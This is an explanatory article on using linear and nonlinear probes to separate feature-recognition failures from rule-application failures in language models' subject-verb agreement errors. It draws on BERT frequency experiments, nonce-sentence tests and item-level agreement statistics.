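# Using probing classifiers to tell feature-recognition failures from rule-application failures in transformer language models

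## Agreement errors, hidden states and probes

A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" has made an agreement error, because the subject, "keys", is plural and requires "are". The network may have failed to encode that "keys" is plural, or lost that information before it had to predict the verb. Alternatively, it may have had the information but still given "is" a higher probability than "are", perhaps because "is" is the more common word.

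Both failures produce the same wrong word, so researchers can't tell them apart from the output alone. They therefore use probing classifiers, or probes, to examine the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes for each word. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some feature of the input from these hidden states. Here the feature is whether the subject is singular or plural.

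A feature-recognition failure is an error caused by hidden states that lack the needed feature, such as the subject's number, or encode the wrong value for it. A rule-application failure is an error in which the hidden states encode the feature correctly but the model's output does not follow from it as the rule requires. Subject-verb agreement is convenient for studying the difference because the feature has only two values and the right answer is rarely in dispute.

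### The rule and the tests for it

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, who used probes to sort a model's agreement errors into these two kinds, write the rule as

NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb)

To obey it, a model has to

1. find the subject of the verb;
2. register the subject's number;
3. carry that number to the verb slot, the position from which the model predicts the verb;
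4. pick the form of the verb that has this number.

A failure in the first or second step is a feature-recognition failure. A failure in the third is harder to classify. If the network encodes the plural at "keys" but loses it later in the sentence, the feature is present at one position and absent at another, so the classification depends on which position is probed. The fourth step involves a second feature, the number of the verb form itself. A network that has never learned that "combats" is a singular verb can represent the subject's number correctly and still make an agreement error.

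The standard test of the rule uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ only in the point under test. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a language model the words before the verb and checked whether P(are) was greater than P(is). Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built large sets of such pairs automatically. The test only ranks two candidates, and the model might have continued with some other word, so an "error" in this literature is often a wrong preference between two verbs that the model would rarely produce.

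Most sentences are too easy to be a good test of subject-verb agreement. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83% of cases. But a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence still erred in only 4.2% of cases. In ordinary text the verb is often right next to its subject, and when it isn't, the nearest noun still tends to have the same number as the subject.

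Harder sentences contain attractors, which are nouns between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, like "cabinet" in the example. Linzen and colleagues found error rates between 0.4% and 1.4% when no noun intervened or the last intervening noun matched the subject in number. When the last one was an attractor, the rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A Google language model with about a billion parameters erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor.

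Attractors help distinguish the real rule from simpler ones that usually give the same answer. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, put a mismatched noun on each side of the subject. The rules "agree with the first noun" and "agree with the most recent noun" then both produce the wrong verb, and only "agree with the subject" produces the right one.

Meaning is another shortcut. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can predict "bark" without using grammar, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. This produced nonce sentences, which are grammatical but combine words without regard to meaning. For example, "It presents the case for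 marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In English, the accuracy of a model based on counts of five-word sequences fell from 63.4% to 43.4%, while an LSTM's fell from 81.0% to 74.1%. The English set held only 41 original sentences, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The LSTM's accuracy also fell less than the five-word model's in Italian and Russian. In Hebrew it fell more (13.9 points against 10.4), but the LSTM still got 80.8% of the nonce sentences right.

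Nonce sentences also reduce the influence of memorised word pairs. As Wei and Garrette (2021) point out in *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, "dogs run" is far more common than "dogs runs", but "dogs publish" and "dogs publishes" are both so rare that their counts offer little guidance. Nonce sentences are useful for probing too, because if one contains no other cue to number, such as "two" or a second plural verb, any plural that a probe finds at the verb slot has to come from the subject.

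### What a score leaves open

None of this shows which step failed. Linzen and colleagues concede that their task "jointly evaluates" finding the subject and assigning it a number, and their list of errors appears to include failures of both kinds. Their networks predicted a singular verb for "Conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", probably because they treated "conservation" as the head of the phrase. In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", the subject is easy to find, but its number is harder to determine because the writer treats five paragraphs as one amount.

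Breaking the score down by sentence type reveals somewhat more than the average does. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small transformers of 14 to 410 million parameters through training and found phases that the average score hid. Early on, the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after practically any subject. Later, they tended to match the verb to the nearest noun, before accuracy finally rose in all conditions. But both tendencies favour "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and neither shows whether the model also encodes "keys" as plural. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, describe the same limit of behavioural tests. The seven open models they studied, of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, reliably tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences,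 but finding out how they do so requires examining their internal states.

Recent models seldom make agreement errors in ordinary text, though attractors still affect their probabilities. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared human reading times with surprisal, −log₂ P(word | preceding words), measured in bits, from eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters. After "The slogan on the poster", the wrong verb "were" was 7.2 bits more surprising than "was". Changing "poster" to "posters" reduced the gap by 2.3 bits, to 4.9. The correct verb was still about thirty times as probable, so on average the attractor weakened the models' preference for it without reversing it. With plural subjects, the attractor reduced the gap by only 0.35 bits. Human readers also show attraction mainly when a plural noun follows a singular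 subject.

The match broke down in relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where the distracting noun comes before the subject "officer". The models' results differed, and none reproduced the human pattern. Ten of the eleven models gave the correct verb after "officers" a higher probability when the other noun did not match in number, although interference should lower it. These models are far smaller than the best current ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, found that attractors still matter in Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model that takes in images as well as text. The accuracy of its 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions falls as the number of attractors rises from zero to three.

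### How a transformer gets to a verb

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for others. In Pythia-70m, a small open research model, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds" (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). Agreement tests therefore usually use only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens.

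A table supplies a starting vector for each token, 512 numbers long in Pythia-70m. Six layers then revise it. Each layer ℓ adds two contributions to the vector of token j, one from attention (O) and one from a small feed-forward network (m):

r_j^ℓ = r_j^(ℓ−1) + O_j^ℓ + m_j^ℓ

The running total r_j^ℓ is the hidden state of token j at layer ℓ. In this model, a five-token prompt produces thirty hidden states, not counting the five starting vectors.

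The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so information can pass between tokens only through attention. To update token j, an attention head computes Σ a_ji v_i, where a_ji is the weight it gives to each available token i and v_i is a vector computed from that token's hidden state. Solinsky and Pakhomov hypothesize that attention carries the information needed for agreement in "The man I saw yesterday". The vector for "man" would contain a singular feature, probably from the start. In a later layer, a head would give "man" a high weight while updating "yesterday", copying the feature into the hidden state of "yesterday". The feature would remain there until the final layer, where it would raise the scores of "is", "says" and "does". They tested this hypothesis by altering features inside the model.

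Pythia is a left-to-right model, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Its verb slot is the last token before the verb. BERT predicts a masked token from the rest of the sentence, using attention in both directions, and its verb slot is the masked token.

The last step belongs to the output head, the final linear map that turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. It holds a vector u for each word, and the score is the dot product u·h. (Models normalise h first, and BERT passes it through one more small layer; both are left out here, as are any constant terms.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and for two verb forms the result reduces to

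ln [P(are) / P(is)] = (u_are − u_is)·h

The choice between the singular and plural forms therefore depends on one hidden state and one fixed direction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) similarly measures a singular-plural margin from the last token's hidden state in six models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to a Qwen2.5 model (32 billion).

After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gives the wrong verb "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that such reversals are common among improbable verbs and do not occur among probable ones. The model scores all these verbs from the same hidden state. If it can rank the probable verbs correctly from that state, the error with "shoots" is unlikely to come from a failure to encode that the subject is plural.

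### The probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability:

p(plural | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as "plural". This is logistic regression, which Studdiford and Misra also used for their probes on Qwen3-VL.

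To train a probe, researchers collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, run each one through the language model, and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer together with its label y (1 for plural, 0 for singular). They then adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the true label a low probability:

−Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

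The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained. If training also changed the model, it might add plural information to the hidden states, and the probe's success would not show that the information was already there.

Probe accuracy should be measured on held-out examples. A probe with hundreds of weights can learn that the states after "keys" and "dogs" go with the label "plural" without finding anything that plural nouns share. Testing on new sentences with the same nouns would not expose this, so a stricter test holds out the words too. Studdiford and Misra use entirely different subjects, attractors and verbs in their training and test sets. The two labels should also be equally frequent. In the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of subjects were singular, so a probe that ignored the hidden state and always answered "singular" would score 68%. A feature is decodable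 by a given kind of probe if that kind of probe can predict it on held-out examples.

A linear probe can find a feature only if a flat boundary separates the two classes. Suppose that the first two components of the hidden state had the same sign for plural subjects and different signs for singular ones. The state would encode grammatical number, but no choice of w and b would recover it. A small neural network could recover it, because it has a nonlinear layer between h and the sigmoid. Wei and colleagues used probes of this type. However, a more powerful probe can also learn to compute features that the hidden state does not plainly contain.

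An invented example with hidden states of three numbers shows how a probe could tell the two failures apart. The trained probe has w = (1, 0, −0.5) and b = −0.5, and the output head has u_are = (1, −1, 0) and u_is = (0, 2, 0). Two networks share this probe and output head, and both have just processed "The keys to the cabinet". They differ only in the hidden state at the verb slot.

| Hidden state h | w·h + b | p(plural) | Score of "are" | Score of "is" |
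|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0 |

Both networks favour "is" by one point, which makes it e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "are", so a minimal-pair test could not tell them apart. The probe classifies the first network's state as plural, which points to a rule-application failure. The plural does push towards "are" through the first number in h, but the second number, which the probe does not use, adds more to "is". In the other network, the probe classifies the state as singular, which is the wrong value, and the verb follows from it as the rule requires, so this is a feature-recognition failure.

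## The BERT frequency study: two probes for one kind of error

Wei and colleagues used probes to sort the agreement errors of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Many of these errors depended on how often a verb appeared in the training text. A network might get a rare verb wrong because it never learned which form is singular, a feature-recognition failure, or because it favours common words whatever the subject is, a rule-application failure. To separate the two, the researchers trained their own copies of BERT on text in which they controlled how often each of 60 verbs appeared.

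### Three hypotheses

An idealized symbolic learner has the categories "singular" and "plural" and the agreement rule. It puts every word in the right category and always finds the subject, so how often a word appeared in its training text doesn't affect its output.

An item-specific learner has no such categories. It works from a record of which words occurred together. If a subject and a verb never occurred together, it has no basis for choosing the verb's form.

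A symbolic learner with noisy observations has the right rule and the right categories, but it sometimes puts a word in the wrong category or identifies the wrong noun as the subject. If it classified "run" as a singular verb, it would produce "the dog run" while still following its rule.

| Hypothesis | Subject and verb never seen together | Rare words | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized symbolic learner | No loss | No effect | Makes none |
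| Item-specific learner | Close to guessing | More errors | Missing word pairs |
| Symbolic learner with noisy observations | Little loss | More errors | Misread number of subject or verb |

Wei and colleagues regard the idealized and item-specific learners as theoretical extremes, and expected BERT to fall between them. The noisy learner is one specific proposal for what lies between. Under this proposal, every agreement error is a feature-recognition failure, which probes can check.

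### Training on controlled text

Wei and colleagues could not use the public version of BERT because nobody can count the words in all of its training text. Part of that text was a collection of books that is no longer available. They trained their own model on English Wikipedia alone, about 2.3 billion tokens, and it scored about as well as the public one on standard tests of language understanding.

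Training from scratch also let them choose the vocabulary, so they could make both forms of every test verb single tokens. "Combat" and "combats" are therefore unrelated symbols to the network. It can't use the final "s" to tell them apart by number, so it has to learn the number of each form from the sentences that contain it.

The researchers tested the model on 23,298 natural sentences from Wikipedia and 7,526,400 nonce sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". They made the nonce sentences by combining 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, each in the singular and the plural. They rejected 381 of 600 candidate frames because something other than the subject revealed whether it was singular or plural. One of the researchers then took the test on 154 sentences and got 153 right.

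BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of natural sentences and 16.8% of nonce sentences. On nonce sentences the rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in at least one training sentence, and 17.6% when they never had. A learner that picked whichever form had occurred more often with that subject would have got 41.2% of the seen pairs wrong and would have had to guess on the rest. On natural sentences the gap was wider, 3.3% against 8.8%. (The overall 3.2% is lower than both, so these figures can't all come from the same count.)

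That is too good for an item-specific learner. But BERT is not an idealized symbolic learner either, because word frequency strongly affects its choices. When the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, BERT erred in 2.2% of nonce sentences. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent, it erred in 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. "Long" is 490 times as frequent as "longs" in the training text, and BERT got "longs" wrong 98.5% of the time.

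These figures don't show which kind of frequency matters. A form that is rare compared with its partner is usually also rare in absolute terms, and either kind of rarity could cause the errors. The researchers therefore took 60 verbs whose two forms are both common in Wikipedia, removed every sentence containing them, and put back as many sentences as each experiment required.

In one series of experiments, Wei and colleagues varied absolute frequency. They trained nine models on data in which each form of each verb occurred between 1 and 10,000 times, always with as many singulars as plurals. These are the error rates on nonce sentences for five of the nine models:

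| Occurrences of each form | Subject and verb seen together | Never seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

The 63.4% comes from only 672 sentences. At ten or more occurrences, the two columns never differ by more than three points, so it made little difference whether the verb had occurred with this particular subject. The verb's overall frequency mattered more. This is stronger evidence against the item-specific learner than the overall error rates are.

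The error rate falls most steeply between 10 and 100 occurrences. In their account of the study, Wei and Garrette treat BERT as reliable with a verb once the training text contains roughly 100 examples of it, but "reliable" is too strong a word for an error rate still above 20%. In principle, one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is a plural verb.

The other series varied the ratio between each verb's singular and plural forms. For 30 of the verbs, the researchers changed the count of the singular and kept the plural constant, and for the other 30 they did the reverse. The constant count was 100 in some models and 1,000 in others, while the changing count ranged from 1 to 10,000. BERT wrongly chose the competing form more often as that form became more common, even though the count of the correct form stayed the same.

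### The two probes

To find out where these errors came from, Wei and colleagues trained one probe for the subject's number and another for the verb form's number.

| | Subject probe | Verb probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Final hidden state of the masked verb | Hidden state of the visible verb, with the subject noun masked |
| Label | Number the verb should have | Number of the verb form |
| Training set | 150 nouns in 50 frames | 331 verbs in 56 frames |
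| Test set | Other nouns in other frames | The 60 manipulated verbs in 56 frames |

Only the subject indicates number in these nonce sentences, so a correct answer from the subject probe means that BERT identified the subject, encoded its number and carried that information to the verb position. A wrong answer does not show which step failed.

The verb probe tests for the other feature the rule needs, the verb's number. Masking the noun leaves the verb form as the only clue to number, so the probe can succeed only if the network has learned, say, that "publishes" is singular.

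### The error rate that misreading predicts

Suppose a network always follows the rule but misreads the number of the subject at a rate s, and mixes up the two forms of the verb at a rate v. It picks the wrong form if exactly one of these things goes wrong. If both do, they cancel out. A network that takes "dogs" for singular and "run" for the singular form will write "dogs run". If the two kinds of misreading are independent, the error rate is

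error = s(1 − v) + v(1 − s) = s + v − 2sv

With s = 0.10 and v = 0.08, this gives 0.092 + 0.072 = 0.164.

The verb probe judges one form at a time, though, and the choice involves two. Let v₁ and v₂ be the rates at which the network misreads each of them. If it misreads both, it has them the wrong way round. If it misreads only one, both forms look singular or both look plural, the rule can't decide between them, and the network has to guess. With a correctly read subject, the chance of a wrong choice is

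v = v₁v₂ + ½[v₁(1 − v₂) + v₂(1 − v₁)] = (v₁ + v₂)/2

So the formula still holds, with v as the average misreading rate of the two forms.

Before the experiment, Wei and colleagues predict only that agreement errors should not be more frequent than errors in identifying number. Afterwards, they report that the "combined error rate" of the two probes was close to the agreement error rate, but they give no formula for combining the rates. They may have added them, counted the cases in which at least one probe was wrong, or counted those in which exactly one was.

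| s | v | Sum | At least one wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

The choice between adding the two error rates and using the formula for exactly one misreading matters for the rarest verbs but hardly at all for common ones. If the network can only guess which verb form is which, it can only guess in the agreement test too, however well it reads the subject. The formula then gives 0.50 for any value of s, and BERT scored about 50% on verbs it had seen once in each form. Adding the rates would give a figure ten points too high.

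Independence is a reasonable assumption for the nonce sentences because they combine every noun with every verb, but the predicted error depends on how closely it holds. With s = 0.10 and v = 0.08, the predicted error would be 0.18 if the two misreadings never fell on the same sentence, and only 0.02 if they coincided as often as possible.

### Rare verbs and lopsided pairs

In the models trained on equal numbers of singular and plural forms, the subject probe's error rate stayed flat as verbs became more common. This is expected, since how often a verb appears should not affect whether the network can find the noun. The verb probe made fewer errors on more common verbs, and BERT's agreement errors also fell. Together, the two probes' errors could account for most of the agreement errors. With rare verbs, BERT seems to follow the rule but often misidentifies whether the verb form is singular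 or plural.

For lopsided pairs, by contrast, BERT's agreement errors rose steeply as the competing form became more common, while the verb probe's error rate showed no clear trend. The formula makes this even harder to explain as the result of a noisy learner. As the competitor becomes more common, the network should get better at reading the competitor's number, so v₂ should fall. If v₁ stays the same, the predicted error rate should fall slightly too. BERT's error rate rises instead, so misread verb forms cannot be the cause.

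Wei and colleagues leave two readings open. BERT may represent the rule but still produce errors because its preference for the common form overrides the rule, or it may not represent the rule at all where one form is far more common than the other. Wei and Garrette lean towards the first reading. In their account, BERT has learned that subjects and verbs should agree and that common words are more likely, but it hasn't learned that agreement is mandatory.

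The error rates for lopsided pairs in the ordinary Wikipedia text already favour the overriding view, because the subject's number still influences BERT's choice across these verbs as a group. The nonce sentences use both forms of each verb equally often, so the error rates of 2.2% and 62.5% come from the same verbs. BERT chose the rarer form in 37.5% of the sentences that required it and in 2.2% of those that required the common one. These two sets of sentences differ only in the subject's number, which made BERT about 17 times as likely to choose the rarer form. A model that always picked the common form would have had error rates of 0% and 100%. However, there is little sign that the subject's number influences the choice in an extreme case like "longs", which BERT almost never chose.

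### Weak points in the argument

The probe errors match BERT's errors only in total number. If BERT gets 164 sentences in 1,000 wrong and the formula predicts 164 errors from the probes, the two sets may not share a single sentence. The match makes it plausible that misread verb forms cause the errors with rare verbs, but it does not show that BERT misread the verb in the sentences it got wrong.

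Both probes are also nonlinear, so they may compute grammatical number themselves. The usual check is a control task, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels, but neither the study's main text nor its appendices include one. Testing on unseen nouns and verbs makes memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't show whether BERT's own output head could use what the probe finds. This matters most for the lopsided pairs, where the diagnosis depends on the probe succeeding.

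For rare verbs, the diagnosis rests on the probe failing, so the concern is instead that the probe may miss number information that is present. The probe learned to distinguish singular from plural using 331 verbs whose counts had not been reduced. A verb that occurred ten or thirty times may have an unusual hidden state that encodes its number in a form the probe can't detect. This hardly matters for verbs that occurred once, since BERT's own predictions are also close to chance.

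The verb probe also uses a different representation of the verb from the one BERT relies on in the agreement test. The probe receives the verb's hidden state after BERT has processed the verb in context. In the agreement test, the verb is masked, and the choice depends on the output head's stored vector for each form. The two representations are related because the standard BERT design uses the same stored vectors for input and output. But the probe could classify "combats" correctly from its hidden state even if the output vector for "combats" responds too weakly to a singular subject. The probe would miss this problem, and the resulting errors would look like rule-application failures.

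A probe's accuracy depends only on whether it gives singular or plural the higher probability. Suppose that BERT's hidden state supports a singular subject with 95% probability, and that "combat" is 102 times as frequent as "combats", as it is in the Wikipedia text. A predictor that multiplied each form's probability by its relative frequency would score "combats" at 0.95 and "combat" at 0.05 × 102 = 5.1, so it would choose the plural. The probe would count as correct and the error as a rule-application failure, even though raising the probability of a singular subject to 99.5% would have prevented it.

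### Learning the number of a new noun

The frequency effect that Wei and colleagues found for verbs does not hold for subject nouns. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues found that language models handle some nouns consistently better than others, but that these differences are unrelated to the nouns' frequency, even across a ten-thousandfold range. Wei and colleagues saw the same with their 200 nouns. This may be because the network has to produce the verb but only has to read the noun. Yu and colleagues also report that models can learn the grammatical properties of a new noun from a few examples.

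Such experiments usually don't show whether the model represents the noun as plural or has only learned that it goes with words like "are" and "these". Studdiford and Misra avoided this problem by using pictures to train Qwen3-VL on whether invented nouns were singular or plural. They added two new tokens to the vocabulary, here written "wug" and "wugs", and gave them random starting vectors that favoured neither singular nor plural. They then froze the rest of the network, so that training could change only these two vectors.

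The training material showed either one imaginary creature or two, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The captions were identical except for the new token, and none contained a verb or determiner that depended on its number. The model had no access to the spelling, so the "s" could not help. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking whether the model picked the right token for new pictures, a test that did not involve agreement. For comparison, they taught other copies of the tokens from text alone, using sentences whose grammar revealed the number.

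They then tested verb choice on 2,800 pairs of sentences with zero to three attractors. Whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from text, both versions of Qwen3-VL did better than chance at every number of attractors but worse than they did with real nouns. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 74.4% overall after training on pictures. It scored 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs.

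Co-occurrence with particular verbs can't explain this, because the picture-trained nouns had never occurred with a verb that revealed their number. The network must already have had a mechanism for producing the right verb form before the nouns were added, and that mechanism must respond to number in general. The shortfall is also easier to diagnose here than in BERT, because the network was frozen. The same weights handle real nouns better, so the extra errors must come from the new vectors, which points to a failure of feature recognition. The vectors may encode number too weakly.

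Studdiford and Misra also took the average vector of 500 real singular nouns, subtracted the average vector of their plurals, and measured how far the new tokens' vectors had moved along this direction during training. The singular tokens had moved towards the real singulars and the plural tokens towards the real plurals. Tokens trained on pictures had moved about twice as far as tokens trained on text.

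In another test, they used sentences with real nouns to find ways of changing the model's internal states to make it switch to the other verb form. One method added the weight vector of a linear probe to the hidden state just before the verb, and another added the average difference between singular and plural sentences. They then applied the same changes to sentences with the invented nouns. On average, all four of their methods pushed the verb in the intended direction, and the results did not differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. The model thus seems to process the number of a new noun through the same internal directions it uses for familiar nouns such as "dogs". The study covers only English and two fairly small models from one family. It also tests newly learned nouns, while the errors Wei and colleagues found mostly concerned verbs.

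### Frequency and the rule during training

A network may need word statistics to find an abstract rule, although the three hypotheses treat the two as alternatives. *Collocational bootstrapping* tested this with very small transformers. They were trained on artificial sentences in which all nouns had the same number, so nothing showed whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The experiment varied only how predictable the subject was from the verb.

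The models did not reliably learn to make verbs agree with their subjects when every subject was about equally likely with a given verb, or when each verb nearly always had the same subject. Between these extremes, they learned the correct rule and applied it to subject-verb pairs they had never seen, even with mismatched nouns nearby. Learning that "dog" often goes with "barks" can apparently help a network learn which noun controls the verb, so a model that is sensitive to word pairs may still have learned the rule.

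Michaelov and Arnett found that in models trained on ordinary text, the preference for "is" over "are" appears first, followed by attraction to the nearest noun within the first few hundred training steps, and then by a general rise in accuracy. For other verbs, the initial preference is for the bare form, so "admire" is preferred to "admires" after any subject. Both preferences match the training text, where "is" is more common than "are", but the bare form of other verbs is usually more common than the form with "s".

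One explanation they offer is that transformers first learn how frequent single words are, then which word tends to follow which, and so on to longer sequences. Attraction appeared later when the singular form consisted of two tokens, as this explanation would predict, because the model then has to look one token further back.

This order fits the view that frequency overrides the rule in BERT. If a model prefers common forms before the subject has any influence, the subject has to outweigh that preference, and it may fail to when the frequency ratio is 100 to 1. But Michaelov and Arnett studied left-to-right models, and they call their analysis exploratory.

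### Rare words in other models

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found a similar weakness in GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters. It got 96% of agreement pairs right when the words in the sentence were common and 71% when they were rare. Liu and Kim then gave the model a memory of hidden states from its training text, each stored with the word that came next. At test time, they looked up the 16 stored states most similar to the current one and mixed the words that had followed them into the model's prediction. This raised accuracy on rare words to 83% and lowered accuracy on common words to 95%.

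The lookup starts from the model's own hidden state, so the improvement suggests that this state sometimes contained enough information for the right choice and that the model's normal output did not use it. But the memory also adds evidence about how words are used in the training text, which could make up for a verb form whose number the model never learned, so the gain is compatible with either kind of failure. Liu and Kim also sorted sentences by the average frequency of all their content words, so their results do not isolate the effect of the verb's frequency.

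Newer models have much less trouble with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt a standard set of English minimal pairs with common, rare and very rare words and tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. Overall accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy on agreement held steady or improved slightly. The losses came mostly from contrasts that depend on knowing the particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

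This is consistent with the BERT results, because models trained on trillions of tokens have probably seen even the rarest group of words often enough to learn their grammatical number. A typical word in that group occurs about once in 14 million words. BERT's Wikipedia text would contain it roughly 160 times, just past the steepest part of the learning curve, while a trillion words would contain it about 70,000 times. However, White and Arase did not vary the relative frequency of a verb's two forms, so their results don't show whether these models still choose the wrong form when it is a hundred times as common as the right one.

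## Matching probe results to errors item by item

Wei and colleagues compared only the total numbers of probe errors and agreement errors for BERT. Scoring both the probe and the model on every sentence shows whether they fail on the same sentences, and lets researchers provisionally assign a cause to each error.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model gets 160 of 1,000 agreement items wrong. A probe for the subject's number is correct on 96% of the items the model got right and 60% of the items it got wrong.

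| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 806 | 96 | 902 |
| Probe wrong | 34 | 64 | 98 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Each cell has an obvious explanation, but an item can also land there for other reasons.

| Probe | Model | Obvious explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model encodes the number and follows the rule | A shortcut, such as copying the nearest noun, gave the right verb |
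| Wrong | Right | The model found the right verb by luck or by a shortcut | The hidden state encodes the number in a form the probe misses |
| Right | Wrong | Rule-application failure | The number is missing and the probe guessed it, or worked it out from other information |
| Wrong | Wrong | Feature-recognition failure | The number is there and the probe misread it |

A probe for the subject's number also doesn't test whether the model recognized the verb's number. If the model misidentified the number of the verb form, the item still counts as "probe right, model wrong". Detecting that error requires a second probe, like the verb probe in the BERT study.

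Neuroscientists face the same problem, because a decoder may accurately read information about a stimulus from neurons even if the animal never uses that information. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, build on an earlier proposal to look at single trials. If behaviour depends on the neural code, the animal should succeed more often on trials where a decoder reads the stimulus correctly. In the example above, the model is right on 89% of the items where the probe is right (806 of 902) and on 35% of the items where the probe is wrong (34 of 98).

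That is a strong link, but it doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds. Long sentences with several attractors may be hard for the model and the probe for separate reasons. Pica and colleagues also point out that such a result depends on the choice of decoder, which may not read neural activity the way the brain does. They describe a case in which neural activity carries information about the stimulus and also affects the choice, but the part that affects the choice is unrelated to the stimulus. A hidden state could similarly encode "plural" in one direction and raise the probability of "is" along another.

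Two records of right and wrong answers will also agree to some extent by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared the errors of image classifiers with those of people, give the expected agreement between two unrelated records with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They then use Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to find how far the observed figure exceeds this:

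κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here the model and the probe are both right or both wrong on 870 items (87%). Given their accuracies of 84% and 90.2%, they would agree on 77% of items by chance, so κ is about 0.43.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ still depends on the two accuracies. If either record is perfect, κ is 0 regardless of the other. Suppose the probe made only ten mistakes in the 1,000 items, all on items the model also got wrong. Even with this maximum overlap, κ would be only 0.10. A low κ can therefore mean either that the probe is unrelated to the model's choices or that the probe rarely fails.

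### Correcting for the probe's own mistakes

The simplest diagnosis, which ignores the probe's own mistakes, classes an error as a recognition failure if the probe is also wrong on that item and as a rule-application failure if the probe is right. The probe is wrong on 64 of the 160 errors, so this method gives 40% recognition failures and 60% rule-application failures.

Let a be the probe's accuracy where the hidden state encodes the right number, and c its accuracy where it doesn't. Let r be the probe's accuracy on the model's errors, and m the share of those errors that are due to recognition. The errors are a mixture of the two kinds, so

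r = (1 − m)a + mc

and therefore

m = (a − r) / (a − c)

The example gives r = 0.60, and a = 0.96 if the accuracy on the model's successes is a fair measure of it. The value of c depends on what a recognition failure looks like inside the network. If the number is simply missing, the probe has to guess, so c = 0.5 and

m = 0.36 / 0.46 = 78%

That makes 125 recognition failures, almost twice the raw count. The probe would have been correct by chance on about 63 of them, and the raw count would have included those as rule-application failures.

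If the hidden state instead encodes the wrong value, a probe that reads number correctly 96% of the time will usually report that wrong value. It will give the right answer only when it misreads the state, so c = 0.04 and

m = 0.36 / 0.92 = 39%

This is close to the raw 40% because the probe's mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel. If a fraction q of the recognition failures involve a wrong value and the rest involve a missing one, m is roughly 0.78 / (1 + q), or 52% for an even mix. Depending on q, the same results can support opposite conclusions about which kind of failure is more common.

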